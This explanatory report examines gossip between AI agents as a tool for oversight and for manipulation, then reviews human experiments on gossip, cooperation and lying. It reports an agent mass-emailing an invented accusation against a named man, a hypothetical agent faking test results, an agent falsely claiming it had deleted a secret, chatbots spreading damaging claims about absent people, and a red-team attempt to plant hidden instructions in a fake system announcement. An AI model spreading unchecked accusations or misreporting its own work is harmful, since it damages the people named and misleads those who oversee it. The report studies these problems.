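# Gossip between AI agents as a means of oversight and of manipulation

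## What is gossip, and when do AI agents gossip?

AI agents gossip when one agent tells another what it thinks of a third that isn't in the conversation. For example, suppose three agents do programming work for different owners. Agent A shares a project with agent B and sees B hand in results for tests that B never ran. Agent C has to choose a partner for its next job and has worked with neither of them. A tells C that B faked its results, and C picks a different partner.

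In that exchange, A is the sender, C is the receiver and B is the target. A is also a witness, because it saw B's conduct directly. If A had only heard about the tests from a fourth agent, it would still be the sender, but C would have less reason to believe the report.

In *An integrative definition and framework to study gossip*, Dores Cruz, Nieper and colleagues (2021) went through 6,114 scientific articles and found 324 that define gossip. The definitions share three roles: a sender, a receiver, and a target who isn't there or doesn't know what the other two are saying. Dores Cruz and colleagues treat negativity and informality as matters of degree, so gossip can be praise and can be fairly official, although most people think of it as nasty and informal. They also require that the talk take place "between humans", which fairly described the literature in 2021 but excludes AI agents.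 This report drops that condition and counts only talk that assesses the target, so gossip here means an assessment of an absent third party that one agent or person passes to another. Recommending agent B is gossip under this definition, but reporting that B's owner has moved it to a new server is not.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent" for a program that runs on a language model and can plan and take actions towards a goal over many steps. The agents in the study had email accounts, access to shared chat channels, and files that served as long-term memory, and they could run commands on their own machines. An agent with these tools can store an assessment, send it on, and act on one that it receives.

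### Reputation and the donation game

If A tells enough others about the tests, B acquires a reputation, which is what others believe about its past conduct and use to decide how to treat it. According to *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021), people build someone's reputation from their own dealings with that person, direct observation, and gossip. In a large group nobody can watch everybody, so much of the information has to come from gossip.

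Reputation matters to theorists of cooperation because it makes indirect reciprocity possible, which means helping those who are known to have helped others. Direct reciprocity, or helping those who have helped you, requires the same two parties to meet again. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) breaks indirect reciprocity into two steps. One person observes another helping a third, and later helps the helper.

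Researchers usually study this with the donation game. A donor can either pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*, or refuse, in which case both get nothing. Milinski describes an experiment with Swiss students in which *c* was 2 francs and *b* was 4. A student who gave once and received once came out 2 francs ahead, so a group of givers did better than a group of refusers. But in any single round, the donor did best by keeping the money.

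In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play this game in pairs, and no two agents met twice. A recipient could therefore never return the help, and giving could benefit the donor only if later donors learned of it. The simplest way to inform them is a public record such as the image score, which goes up a point for every act of help and down a point for every refusal. The Swiss students could see each recipient's past choices and mostly favoured those with better records. The gossip version that Zhu and colleagues analyse has no such record. Only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did, and the recipient then broadcasts a message about it to everyone else.

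### When agents pass on assessments

Most of the recorded gossip among AI agents happened because a person arranged for it. Zhu and colleagues' system has a component that writes evaluative messages about what an agent has just witnessed. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes RepuNet, a system that gives agents slightly more choice. After each interaction, the program prompts the agent to evaluate how satisfied it is with the other agent's behaviour, then to answer yes or no on whether to gossip. An agent that answers yes picks a listener from its record of relationships and reputations.

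Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to tell whether an assessment posted under an agent's name comes from the agent or its operator. Moltbook, a Reddit-style platform for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that human operators use prompts and configuration files to shape what these agents post, and can also post in bulk by script. Two apparent spam campaigns on the platform produced 7,179 posts.

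The closest thing to unprompted gossip comes from Shapira and colleagues, who had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break a handful of agents. One researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to check their email and handle all replies, both posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's and warned that the researcher was "running the same pattern on both of us". Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests from her. Nobody had asked for a warning, although the shared channel and the reminder created an opportunity for one. The target was a human, but the roles are the same as when the target is an agent. This single exchange between two agents shows that such gossip can happen, but not how often.

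The exchange prompted the researchers to try a more hostile test. One of them posed as the owner of an agent named Ash, told it about an invented emergency in which a named man was threatening people, and asked it to spread the word. Ash emailed its whole contact list and others beyond it. It also tried to get a post onto Moltbook, which failed only because of an unrelated suspension. Within minutes, several people in the study were asking what was going on.

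### Gossip without concern for truth

The philosophers Krueger and Osler (2025) argue in *AI Gossip* that ordinary chatbots gossip, even ones that do little besides answer questions. They start from other writers' claim that a chatbot that produces falsehoods is bullshitting rather than lying or hallucinating. Bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, means making statements without caring whether they are true. Human gossips often don't know or care whether a story is true either, so a chatbot's indifference to truth doesn't disqualify it from gossiping.

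On their account, gossip differs from the rest of a chatbot's bullshit in that its subject is absent and its content is "juicy". Juicy information is not common knowledge, and it typically concerns the breach of some norm. Saying that a colleague is a nightmare to work with would therefore count as gossip, but not saying that they have had a bad cold for a few days.

Their main example is the journalist Kevin Roose. In early 2023 Roose, then at the *New York Times*, published an account of a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The article went viral and Microsoft severely limited the chatbot. Afterwards readers began sending Roose screenshots of other chatbots that turned hostile when his name came up. Google's Gemini answered one question about him by saying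 that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". Meta's Llama 3, a model with no connection to Bing, produced a rant of several paragraphs that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

Writers disagree about how this came about. Roose's explanation, in a 2024 article that Longreads excerpts, is that developers scraped the many stories about Sydney from the web and trained newer models on them, and that these models learned to link his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot. Krueger and Osler know of no human who had accused Roose of sensationalism or of manipulating Sydney, so they infer that the charges originated with the bots and spread from one to the next in the background. The web developer Bjarnason argues in *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end* that a chatbot reproduces the most plausible response given what people have written online, and that people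 online had been rude about Roose.

Nobody in this dispute examined the training data. Still, a columnist with a viral article was very likely accused of sensationalism, and Bjarnason's account needs fewer steps. So the Roose case is weak evidence that one chatbot passed anything to another, but decent evidence that chatbots give users unproven and damaging assessments of absent people. Krueger and Osler give other examples of such assessments, including ChatGPT's false claim that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery.

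What Roose did next supports a different worry of theirs, that people will plant gossip in chatbots for the chatbots to spread. He tried to manipulate chatbots into liking him and reports that it "worked, sort of". The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl telling him that chatbots are "highly suggestible" to text that someone puts online and a model then memorises.

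Krueger and Osler call gossip between bots "feral". Among people, juicier gossip is better, but only up to a point. Someone who tells a wildly implausible story about a mutual acquaintance loses the listener's trust, and the listener may doubt their other stories too. Krueger and Osler argue that bots face no such penalty, so a story can become more exaggerated as bots pass it on, without any human noticing.

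This argument is theoretical, and the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied fit it only in part. Ash forwarded a serious accusation without checking it. But when another researcher tried to get an agent to publish a fake system announcement, the agent decoded the hidden instructions, described them as "harm amplification" and refused. The announcement was meant to make other agents leak their identifiers and spread false news of a data wipe. Gossip between agents can become "feral", but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

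### Does gossip need a motive or a friend?

Some definitions of gossip include the sender's intentions, so one might object that a program cannot gossip. *Silence Is Golden. Six Reasons Inhibiting the Spread of Third-Party Gossip* counts information as gossip only if it is evaluative, the sender would not have shared it in the target's presence, and the sender considers it valuable to the receiver. By this definition, a chatbot's answer about Roose is not gossip if the chatbot would have given Roose the same answer.

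Krueger and Osler agree that chatbots have no consciousness and no motives. They defend the label "gossip" on practical grounds, because it picks out harms to a person's standing among other people, which differ from the harm a user suffers by believing a chatbot that recommends eating rocks. That seems right as far as it goes, and the objection about consciousness and motives is weaker for agents than for chatbots, because a RepuNet agent selects what to pass on and to whom, even if its designers put that step there. Whether anything like an intention lies behind the selection is a separate question, and C avoids B in either case. Shapira and colleagues say that when they write that an agent "believed" or "refused" something, they mean only its observable behaviour and its reports about itself, and "tells" and "warns" can be read the same way.

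The other objection is that AI agents lack the social bond that gossip requires. According to *Brokering or Sitting Between Two Chairs?*, researchers usually count a good relationship between sender and receiver as a critical condition for gossip. In one American firm, friendship predicted negative gossip, while working ties were enough for positive gossip. Krueger and Osler reply that when the receiver is a human user, a one-sided feeling of closeness may be enough, and companies give chatbots memory, a chatty tone and a voice precisely to create that feeling. They concede that the bond is missing when bots talk to other bots.

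That concession matters more than they acknowledge. Among people, the bond limits who hears a damaging story and gives the listener some reason to trust the teller. An agent without friends can send an accusation to its entire address book, as Ash did. Talk between agents can still be called gossip without such a bond, but it is likely to spread differently from gossip among people.

### Things that resemble gossip

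Suppose A sends the same message to an overseer, the person or organisation responsible for detecting and correcting misconduct by agents, instead of to C. C can only avoid B, whereas the overseer can demand the test logs or shut B down. Under the broad definition, such a complaint might still count as formal gossip. In Social Science Space's *Have You Heard the Latest About Workplace Gossip?* (2021), the researchers behind that definition suggest studying performance reviews in this way. It still helps to distinguish complaints from gossip, because an agent that complains is asking someone with authority to investigate, and an agent that gossips usually isn't.

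A numerical rating leaves out most of what A told C. An image score of 3 could belong to an agent that helped three times and never refused, or to one that helped ten times and refused seven. The score also doesn't record whom the agent refused or why.

An agent's report about itself is not gossip, even if it is false, because it has no absent target. For example, Ash once announced that it had deleted a secret when the data was still recoverable. B's fake test results are also a self-report, and A's message is useful to C because it contradicts them.

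Finally, engineers who build distributed computer systems use "gossip protocol" to mean a method of spreading data, such as the latest version of a database entry. Each machine repeatedly copies what it has to a few others until all of them have it. The method has only the name in common with gossip, because no machine assesses another's conduct. Zhu and colleagues also call part of their system a gossip protocol, but they mean rules for broadcasting a judgement of another agent in one of five graded tones.

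### One message, two uses

A's message reads the same whether or not B faked anything. A may have seen that the tests never ran, or it may have misread a log. It may also want C's job for itself and could be making a false accusation, a report that blames the target for misconduct that did not happen. If A stood to gain from B's success, it could instead send false praise, a report that credits the target with good conduct that did not happen.

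In the model in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* (Wu, Számadó and colleagues, 2021), the receiver relies on the sender to learn whether the target is a cooperator or a cheat. The sender knows, and it informs or misleads the receiver depending on how the outcomes for the other two affect its own. The model simplifies by having the receiver believe whatever it hears, but C is not in a much better position if it has no record of B. Giardini and colleagues note that people protect themselves by discounting gossip when they suspect that the sender has something to gain. To do the same, C would need some idea of A's interests, and it may not know who operates A or what A's instructions are.

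An overseer who reads the message starts from the same position. If the message is true, the overseer learns of faked work that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, but if it is false, the overseer may remove an honest agent and leave the dishonest one with the job. The agents Doug and Ash each sent an alert about a named person who was not there to answer. Doug described requests that the researcher had really made, while Ash described an emergency that somebody had invented. To tell which alert was true, a reader had to look outside the messages, at the requests in Doug's own correspondence and the identity of the person who had given Ash its instructions.

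## Does gossip make people cooperate?

People usually cooperate more when others can gossip about them. But in most of the experiments behind that claim, the people who couldn't gossip were strangers who knew nothing about one another. When people have some other way to learn how a person has behaved, gossip adds less, and in one simulation it mostly did harm.

### Do people act on what they hear?

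Gossip can't change much unless the people who hear it act on it. *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people do. In the study, 14 groups of nine students played a donation game for real money, in which a donor could pay €1.25 to give the recipient €2. In some rounds the donor saw the recipient's record of giving and refusing. Students also wrote short comments about other players, such as "He's a Scrooge, watch out", and in other rounds the donor saw only a comment.

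Donors gave more often after a positive comment than after a negative one, so gossip did spread reputations, though less clearly than the record did. Donors who read a comment gave less often to generous players and more often to stingy ones than donors who saw the record did, probably because some writers had seen only two of the target's six decisions and readers allowed for that.

Gossip influenced donors even when they could see the recipient's record and the gossip added no information about their conduct. According to Live Science's *Study: Gossip Trumps Truth*, donors gave 62% of the time when they saw only the record, 75% when they also saw a positive comment and 50% when they also saw a negative one. Some donors even followed a comment whose writer another player had called a "nasty miser".

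### Gossip among strangers

*Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014) used a public goods game, which is a donation game for groups. Four players each get 10 points and choose how many to put in a common fund. The experimenters double the fund and split it equally among the four. A player gets back half a point for each point they put in, so each does best by contributing nothing. But if all four put in everything, they all double their points.

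The 216 participants played three versions of this game for six rounds each, and within a version nobody met the same person twice. One was the basic game. In the gossip version, players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then send a note about one of them to that person's next group. In the exclusion version, the next group read the notes and voted on whom to exclude before playing. A player who received two votes sat out the round and earned nothing.

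Players contributed an average of 17.5 out of a possible 60 points in the basic version, 29.8 with gossip, and 42.9 with gossip and exclusion. Each increase is about three quarters of a standard deviation or slightly more, which is large for this kind of experiment. The last average counts excluded players as contributing zero, so it understates what the remaining players gave. Contributions fell from round to round in the basic version, fell more slowly with gossip, and rose only when players could exclude each other.

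Players used 85% of their chances to gossip in the gossip version, and they wrote mostly about people who had contributed less than the rest of their group. The more negative the notes about someone, the more likely the next group was to vote that person out. Players who returned after an exclusion contributed 2.9 points more than they had before it, while others raised their contributions by 0.3 over the same period. Some of that gap probably arose because people who have given very little have more room to increase their contributions. Exclusion lowered earnings at first, because a smaller group has a smaller fund, but by the fifth round individual players earned most in the version that allowed it.

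Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, compared gossip with the remedy economists had studied most, letting players pay to fine each other. They recruited 265 Americans online for a four-round public goods game with new partners every round. Some players could send free notes about group members to those members' next partners. Others could spend a point to take three points from someone. A third set of players could do both, and a control group could do neither.

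Players who could gossip contributed 7.4 of their 10 points per round, against 6.4 for those who could not (p = 0.051, which just misses the usual threshold). Compared with the control group, the effect of gossip was 0.38 standard deviations and that of punishment was 0.17. The effect of gossip was about half as large as in Feinberg and colleagues' game. This may be partly because these players contributed over 6 points even without gossip, whereas players in the basic version of Feinberg and colleagues' game averaged about 3.

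Gossip and punishment differed more clearly in their effect on earnings than on contributions. Over the four rounds, players earned 64 points when they could gossip and 56 when they could not. They earned 55 points when they could punish and 65 when they could not, because fines cost both sides money. Adding gossip to punishment made up most of the loss.

Wu and colleagues conclude that gossip can be more effective and efficient than punishment. The efficiency claim is well supported, as long as gossip is free, but the effectiveness claim is weaker because it depends on comparing two effect sizes that are not firmly established. Punishment also seemed to start working only in the last two of the four rounds, and people had little time to learn that they would be fined.

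The same participants then played a trust game without gossip or punishment. An investor with 10 points sends some of them to a responder, the experimenters triple the amount, and the responder decides how much to send back. Investors who had earlier been able to gossip sent 7.9 points, compared with 6.4 for the others, and responders returned 40% of what they received rather than 32%. The effect of gossip therefore continued after participants could no longer gossip, at least for the two rounds that Wu and colleagues observed.

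### Fear, choice and norms

Gossip could produce these results in at least three ways. People may behave better because they fear being talked about. They may use what they hear to pick better partners or to refuse help to bad ones. Or they may learn from gossip what the group expects of them. One note in Wu and colleagues' game said that a player had given only half and was "probably kind of a jerk". A newcomer who read it would learn that half is not enough.

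Fear of gossip is the easiest mechanism to isolate. *Concerns about reputation via gossip promote generous allocations in an economic game* (Piazza and Bering, 2008) reports an experiment using a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Piazza and Bering told half the dividers that the recipient would discuss the decision with a third party, and those dividers gave more. The dividers had no partner to choose and had heard no gossip, so the extra generosity has to come from the prospect of being discussed.

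The first round of Feinberg and colleagues' game gives similar evidence, because nobody had yet read a note. Players contributed 4.9 points in the basic version, 6.0 when they knew others could gossip, and 6.8 when they knew others could also exclude them. These differences come from expectations alone, but some players may have given more because they expected everyone else to, rather than because they feared gossip or exclusion.

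If the first-round gaps had persisted for all six rounds, gossip would have added about 7 points in total and exclusion about 5 more. Gossip actually added about 12 points, and exclusion about 13 more. So most of the benefit of exclusion appeared only after notes began to circulate and groups began to use them in votes. This is the best evidence in these experiments for partner choice, but players may also have cooperated more because seeing someone voted out made them fear the same.

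In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, Giardini, Vilone and colleagues (2021) kept gossip constant and varied how much it mattered to be chosen for a team. Competitive altruism is the idea that people try to be more generous than others so that good partners will pick them. In the experiment, 160 students in Valencia played two blocks of ten public goods rounds. After each block, they could spend five minutes sending messages about whether others cooperated. Two randomly selected leaders then picked teams for a final, more lucrative round. In one treatment both teams were paid for that round, and in the other only the team that contributed more was paid.

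Students in the competitive treatment contributed more, and the difference was clearer in the second block, just before the leaders chose. They also kept contributing towards the end, when players in public goods games usually stop. So the chance of being picked for a good team makes people more generous when others learn about their reputation through gossip. But students in both treatments could gossip, so we can't tell from this experiment how gossip itself affected contributions.

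None of these experiments isolates the learning of norms. Wu and colleagues' trust game comes close, because players could no longer gossip or choose a partner, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for earlier earnings. But habit or a general belief that people in this experiment are decent could also explain the effect. Wu and colleagues also concede that the chance to communicate may itself have helped. Sommerfeld and colleagues' donors followed comments even though they had the full record, so they were apparently responding to another person's verdict and not to new facts. That resembles learning a norm, but the comments lowered giving in some cases and raised it in others. A proper test would have people read notes about strangers they will never meet, and then play where nobody can talk about them.

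### A simulation in which gossip mostly does harm

Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, object that experiments like Feinberg and colleagues' compare gossip with having no reputations, so a rise in cooperation could come from gossip in particular or from any information about people's past conduct. They add that experimenters have mostly studied gossip meant to help the receiver. They examined both points in a simulation with simple programmed agents and no human participants.

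In each round the agents meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Each then tells its current partner something about its previous partner. Each agent has a separate probability of cooperating with every other agent, which starts at around 50%. This probability rises by a fixed step when the other agent cooperates and falls by the same step when the other agent defects. Older information counts for less. With a step of 25 percentage points, for example, an agent that starts at 50% and sees a partner defect has a 25% chance of cooperating if the two meet again in the next round. Gossip about an agent changes the probability in the same way as direct experience.

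The simulation has three types of gossiper. "Pro-social" gossipers report truthfully what their last partner did. "Pro-self" gossipers always report that their last partner defected, to look better by comparison. "Emotion-venting" gossipers complain truthfully about partners who defected but keep quiet about those who cooperated. Testori and colleagues compared groups of each type with groups in which agents relied only on their own experience.

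When the program paired agents at random, truthful gossip had no detectable effect on cooperation (p = 0.67), and the other two types lowered it substantially. The result for truthful gossip depends on how often the agents cooperate at the start. At 50%, good and bad news arrive equally often and cancel out. Testori and colleagues therefore also mixed agents that started at around 70% with agents that started at around 30%. Truthful gossip then raised cooperation if the more cooperative agents were in the majority and lowered it if they were in the minority.

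They also tried a more forgiving rule, under which agents ignore bad news about another agent until they have received more than three pieces of it. Truthful gossip now helped, because only good news counted at first. But the advantage was largest in the first 500 rounds, and by about round 1,000 most agents had a bad reputation with most of the others. Gossip gave agents more information, so they reached the limit sooner. With pro-self or venting gossip they reached it quickly, and cooperation fell much further than under the ordinary rule.

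Letting agents choose their partners mattered far more than any of this. After 50 rounds with random partners to gather information, agents paired up according to reputation, and group cooperation rose from 15–25% to 85–90% whatever kind of gossip they heard. Cooperative agents found each other and stayed together. This agrees with Feinberg and colleagues' result that gossip worked much better when combined with exclusion, but it suggests that agents who can stay with a good partner don't need much gossip.

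In the simulation, however, an agent's willingness to cooperate depends on its starting tendency and on what it has seen and heard about its partner, not on the prospect of being discussed. The model therefore omits fear of gossip, which is the route to cooperation with the cleanest experimental support. It also omits partner choice, because it pairs agents at random. Hearsay in this model can only make agents treat each other better or worse, so it isn't very surprising that negative hearsay lowers cooperation.

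Gossip may still discourage cooperation among people. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that contributions declined in the gossip version of their experiment partly because a note about a selfish player made the next group afraid of being exploited. Players who couldn't exclude the selfish player could protect themselves only by contributing less, which also hurt everyone else in the group.

### Compared with what?

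Testori and colleagues' criticism of control groups holds despite the weaknesses of their model. Suppose agent A warns agent C that agent B faked its tests. If C knows nothing about B, even a rough report is useful. If C has worked with B many times, the report adds only one more observation, which may be wrong. If C can open B's test logs, it has little reason to listen to A. An experimenter who measures the value of gossip only in the first case will overestimate its value in general.

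People cooperate without gossip when they can observe reputations directly. Milinski describes an experiment that alternated rounds of a public goods game with rounds of a donation game, in which donors could see how each recipient had behaved in both. Contributions to the common fund stayed at their high starting level until the experimenters announced that no more donation rounds would follow, and then collapsed. Researchers who compare gossip only with total ignorance attribute the whole effect of reputation to gossip, even though an accurate record might have produced as much cooperation or more.

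Few experiments compare gossip with a record of past decisions, and those that do don't clearly favour gossip. In *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski, 2008), 132 students decided on three occasions whether to give to the same recipient. They saw the recipient's six past decisions on one occasion, a single comment on another, and three comments by different writers on another. Every writer had seen all six decisions.

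Donors distinguished better between generous and stingy recipients when they saw three comments about a recipient than when they saw the recipient's record. Each additional gift in a recipient's past raised the share of donors who gave by about 14 percentage points with three comments, 10 with one comment, and 9 with the record. The recipient's past conduct explained 98% of the variation in giving with three comments and 46% with the record. These two percentages come from only six group averages and could easily change in another sample.

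In the game run by Sommerfeld and colleagues, seeing several comments about a recipient helped donors direct their money to people who had given more often, but did not lead them to give more overall. In the fitted lines, giving to a recipient who had given three times out of six was about 55% with the record, 45% with one comment and 43% with three. Giving to a recipient who had given every time was 80%, 75% and 84%. Testori and colleagues cite the study as a case in which gossip increased cooperation, which seems too generous. Sommerfeld and colleagues also note that nobody in their game had anything to gain by lying.

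The right control group depends on the decision being made. The comparison used by Feinberg and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues favours gossip, and it is relevant to someone deciding whether to let strangers talk about each other when they have no other information. It is of very little use to someone who could publish an accurate record instead. People seem to adjust how much they gossip in roughly this way. Neuroscience News' *Psst! Have You Heard That Gossip Isn’t All Bad?* describes a group game in which players talked about others more when they could observe only a few members of their group, and moved on to other topics when they could see everyone.

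### Gossip in everyday life

The "mostly" in Testori and colleagues' conclusion results from their choice of gossipers, since two of the three types they modelled spread only bad news. How much this matters depends on how common such gossip is, which diary studies can help estimate.

*Gossip and reputation in everyday life* (Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 309 Dutch adults who answered up to four text-message surveys a day for ten days. In each one, they reported whether they had passed on or received information since the last survey about someone who was absent or unaware of the exchange. They completed 9,923 surveys and described 5,284 instances of gossip, so a little over half the surveys included one. That count is a minimum, because people could describe only one instance per survey. It also includes neutral news, and only about 36% of the surveys included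 gossip that assessed someone.

Participants rated 36% of the instances of gossip as negative, 33% as positive and 31% as neutral. A group in which everyone reports only misconduct doesn't look like ordinary life, though self-serving and angry gossip surely exists, and people may have kept their nastier remarks from the researchers.

Much of this gossip could also support cooperation. About 61% of the instances concerned whether the target could be trusted, and 75% came from the sender's first-hand experience. Only 15% concerned a broken rule or norm. When gossip described someone participants knew as trustworthy, they valued the relationship more and said they were more willing to help that person and less inclined to avoid them. That last analysis covers only 335 instances and measures what people intended to do, not what they did.

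Testori and colleagues list as a limitation that their agents believe everything they hear, but the Dutch participants who kept diaries were not much more sceptical. They rated the truth of the gossip they received at 6.4 out of 7 on average and considered 63% of it definitely true. They believed it slightly less when the sender and the target had conflicting interests, but hearing the same story from several people made no detectable difference.

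## How often do people gossip falsely, and why does gossip still work?

When people in experiments can lie about each other, between a fifth and a little over a third of their messages are false, and the share rises further when they talk to rivals. Gossip still makes people more trustworthy, at least for the hour or so an experiment lasts. Researchers have proposed several safeguards that might keep gossip truthful for longer, but none has worked reliably in tests.

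The experiments in the previous section provide little evidence about lying. In *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, Giardini and colleagues point out that most studies either test only the threat of gossip, as Piazza and Bering did, or let people gossip when they have nothing to gain by lying, as Feinberg and colleagues did. Such experiments show what mostly honest gossip can do, but not whether gossip stays honest when a sender would benefit from lying.

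### When does a lie pay?

*Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, the paper by Wu and colleagues discussed earlier, gives a rule for when a sender benefits. The sender doesn't take part in the game between the receiver and the target, but gains or loses depending on how each of them does. Let *r* be the sender's stake in the receiver, which is the amount the sender gains for each unit the receiver gains. It is positive if the two are allies and negative if they are rivals. Let *t* be the sender's stake in the target, defined the same way. The sender's outcome is then *r* times the receiver's payoff plus *t* times the target's payoff.

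The sender compares this sum after telling the truth with the sum after lying. If the truth leaves the receiver better off than the lie by an amount *R*, and the target by an amount *T*, honesty pays when

*rR* + *tT* > 0.

Suppose agent A knows that agent B does reliable work. Agent C would gain 3 by hiring B, and B would gain 5. A's owner profits from C's success, so *r* is 0.5, but competes with B's owner, so *t* is −0.4. Telling C the truth is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.5 to A, so A does better by falsely accusing B. If C stood to gain 5, the truth would be worth +0.5, and A would do better by recommending B.

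So the same ties can favour honesty in one situation and lying in another. Wu and colleagues work through four games in which the truth has different effects:

- In the stag hunt, two hunters catch a stag only if both take part. The news that the target will take part helps both.
- In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same snow. A receiver who learns that the target will shovel can stay in the car, which helps the receiver and harms the target.
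- In the donation game, the truth about a generous target costs the receiver *c* and earns the target *b*.
- In the punishment game, a receiver who learns that the target is a cheat pays to fine it, which costs both of them.

The table shows what pays for a sender with each combination of ties.

| Effect of the truth | Friendly to both | Friendly to receiver, hostile to target | Hostile to receiver, friendly to target | Hostile to both |
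|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps both | Truth | Depends | Depends | Lie |
| Helps receiver, harms target | Depends | Truth | Lie | Depends |
| Harms receiver, helps target | Depends | Lie | Truth | Depends |
| Harms both | Lie | Depends | Depends | Truth |

Every column of the table includes at least one case where the sender lies. Even a friend of both parties lies if the truth would start a fight that hurts them both. In the donation game, a sender who likes the receiver and dislikes a generous target does best to call the target stingy, because this saves the receiver the cost *c* and denies the target the benefit *b*. Where the table says "depends", honesty would help one party and hurt the other, so the sender's choice depends on the payoffs and on how much it cares about each party. If *c* is 2 and *b* is 4, a friend of both is honest about a generous target unless its stake in the receiver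 is more than twice its stake in the target.

Wu and colleagues also let senders misjudge the payoffs. The mistakes cluster in the "depends" cells, near the point where lying and telling the truth have equal payoffs. In the other cells, a sender only needs to know who its friends are and whom the truth would help.

The rule follows almost directly from the assumptions that senders care only about these payoffs and that receivers believe whatever they hear. Wu and colleagues know of no direct test of the rule, although the few studies they could compare with it are consistent with it. The rule also makes no prediction about a sender with no stake in either party, who gains equally little from truth and lies. Wu and colleagues concede that a norm of honesty may guide senders instead in some situations, and the experiments suggest that it often does.

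### How often do people lie?

In *Will Any Gossip Do?*, Fonseca and Peters (2017) had 288 people play 15 rounds of the trust game, in which investors entrust money to responders, who may return some of it. Partners changed every round, and nobody had a financial reason to lie. In the gossip version, each investor told the responder's next investor what had happened. In a second version, software passed on the true figures and investors reported only to the experimenters. In a third, investors learned nothing about their responders.

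About 20% of the messages contained at least one false detail, and 53% of investors sent at least one such message. Carelessness probably explains some of these errors, since investors also made false statements to the experimenters, but only about a third as often. Of the investors who later admitted lying, 53% said they had exaggerated to punish a responder who returned too little, and 16% said they had lied to compete with other investors. Those percentages come from few people, because only about half of the investors mentioned accuracy. But the messages fit the punishment motive. When a responder had returned 10% or less, 31% of messages made them look even worse, compared with 10–15% when the responder had returned more.

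The lies did not measurably damage trust. By the last five rounds, investors sent more money with gossip than with no information, and about as much as when the software guaranteed accurate figures. Responders returned roughly twice as large a share with gossip or accurate figures as with neither.

Fonseca and Peters also ran a version in which each investor had a 50% chance of getting a message meant for someone else, and both investors and responders knew this. Compared with ordinary gossip, investors sent less after the first five rounds, and responders returned less throughout. Fonseca and Peters conclude that even highly inaccurate gossip is better than none. That holds for responders, who still returned more than they did without messages, but investors did not send detectably more.

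In *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, Peters and Fonseca (2020) then gave some investors a reason to lie. They had 320 people play 20 rounds in groups of 16. In half the groups, the investors formed two teams, and everyone on the richer team earned a bonus of 5 Australian dollars. An investor's message could go to a teammate or a rival.

Across all groups, 26% of messages were false. In the competing groups, investors lied in 43% of their messages to rivals and 20% of those to teammates. In the other groups, they lied about 20% of the time, regardless of who received the message. Nearly two thirds of the lies that Peters and Fonseca could classify made the target look worse than the truth would have. Yet investors sent about as much money with competition as without it. Responders returned 34% of what they received with competition and 37% without it, but that difference could easily be chance. The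 experiment had only ten groups of each kind, so it could have missed a moderate decline.

The highest overall rate comes from Fonseca and Peters's later study, *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, in which 36% of messages were false when eight investors competed individually and the top four earned a bonus.

### Why did the lies do so little damage?

Many of the lies still gave receivers the right idea of whether a responder was good or bad. Peters and Fonseca distinguish exaggeration, which makes a good responder sound better or a bad one worse, from misrepresentation, which makes a good responder sound bad or a bad one good. One investor explained that after sending 5 tokens and getting 3 back, they would tell teammates they had sent 10 and got nothing, to make sure the teammates didn't invest. In groups without competition, receivers' treatment of responders matched the responders' past conduct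 more closely after exaggeration than after the truth. After misrepresentation, the two no longer matched, and investors used misrepresentation most on rivals.

Exaggeration still does harm. A responder who kept a little too much can get a reputation for keeping everything. And in the competing groups, investors who received exaggerated messages about trustworthy responders earned less than those who received truthful ones.

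Receivers also gave less weight to messages from people with a reason to lie. Without competition, receivers invested 5.2 more tokens out of 10 when told that a responder had returned half the money than when told that the responder had returned none. With competition, the difference was 3.4 tokens if the message came from a teammate and 1.7 if it came from a rival.

This discounting protects receivers, but it also reduces the reward for behaving well, so responders in the competing groups should have returned less. They apparently didn't notice that their reputations mattered less. When asked afterwards, they and the responders in the other groups expected investors to act on messages to about the same degree. If this explanation is right, gossip kept working partly because its targets overestimated its influence. By contrast, responders in the experiment with misdelivered messages knew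 about the errors and returned less from the start.

Dishonest people can also gain at the expense of honest ones while average cooperation stays stable. In the experiment reported in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016), players could pay to make their own records look more cooperative, which is false self-reporting rather than gossip. Overall cooperation hardly changed, but according to *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, a simulation based on the experiment, honest players lost out because dishonest ones deceived them. Giardini and colleagues wrongly cite the experiment as a case in which a few liars make cooperation collapse.

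*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) describes a simulation in which cooperation does collapse. Its 100 programmed players judge each other as good or bad, ask each other for opinions of third players, and adopt the answers. At the start, 80% of players report honestly, and the others may praise everyone, condemn everyone or reverse the truth. Strategies that earn more then spread. Számadó and colleagues ran the simulation 1,700 times under each of four rules for judging conduct. In the main version, cooperation survived in at most 96 of the 1,700 runs under any rule, and under one rule it never survived.

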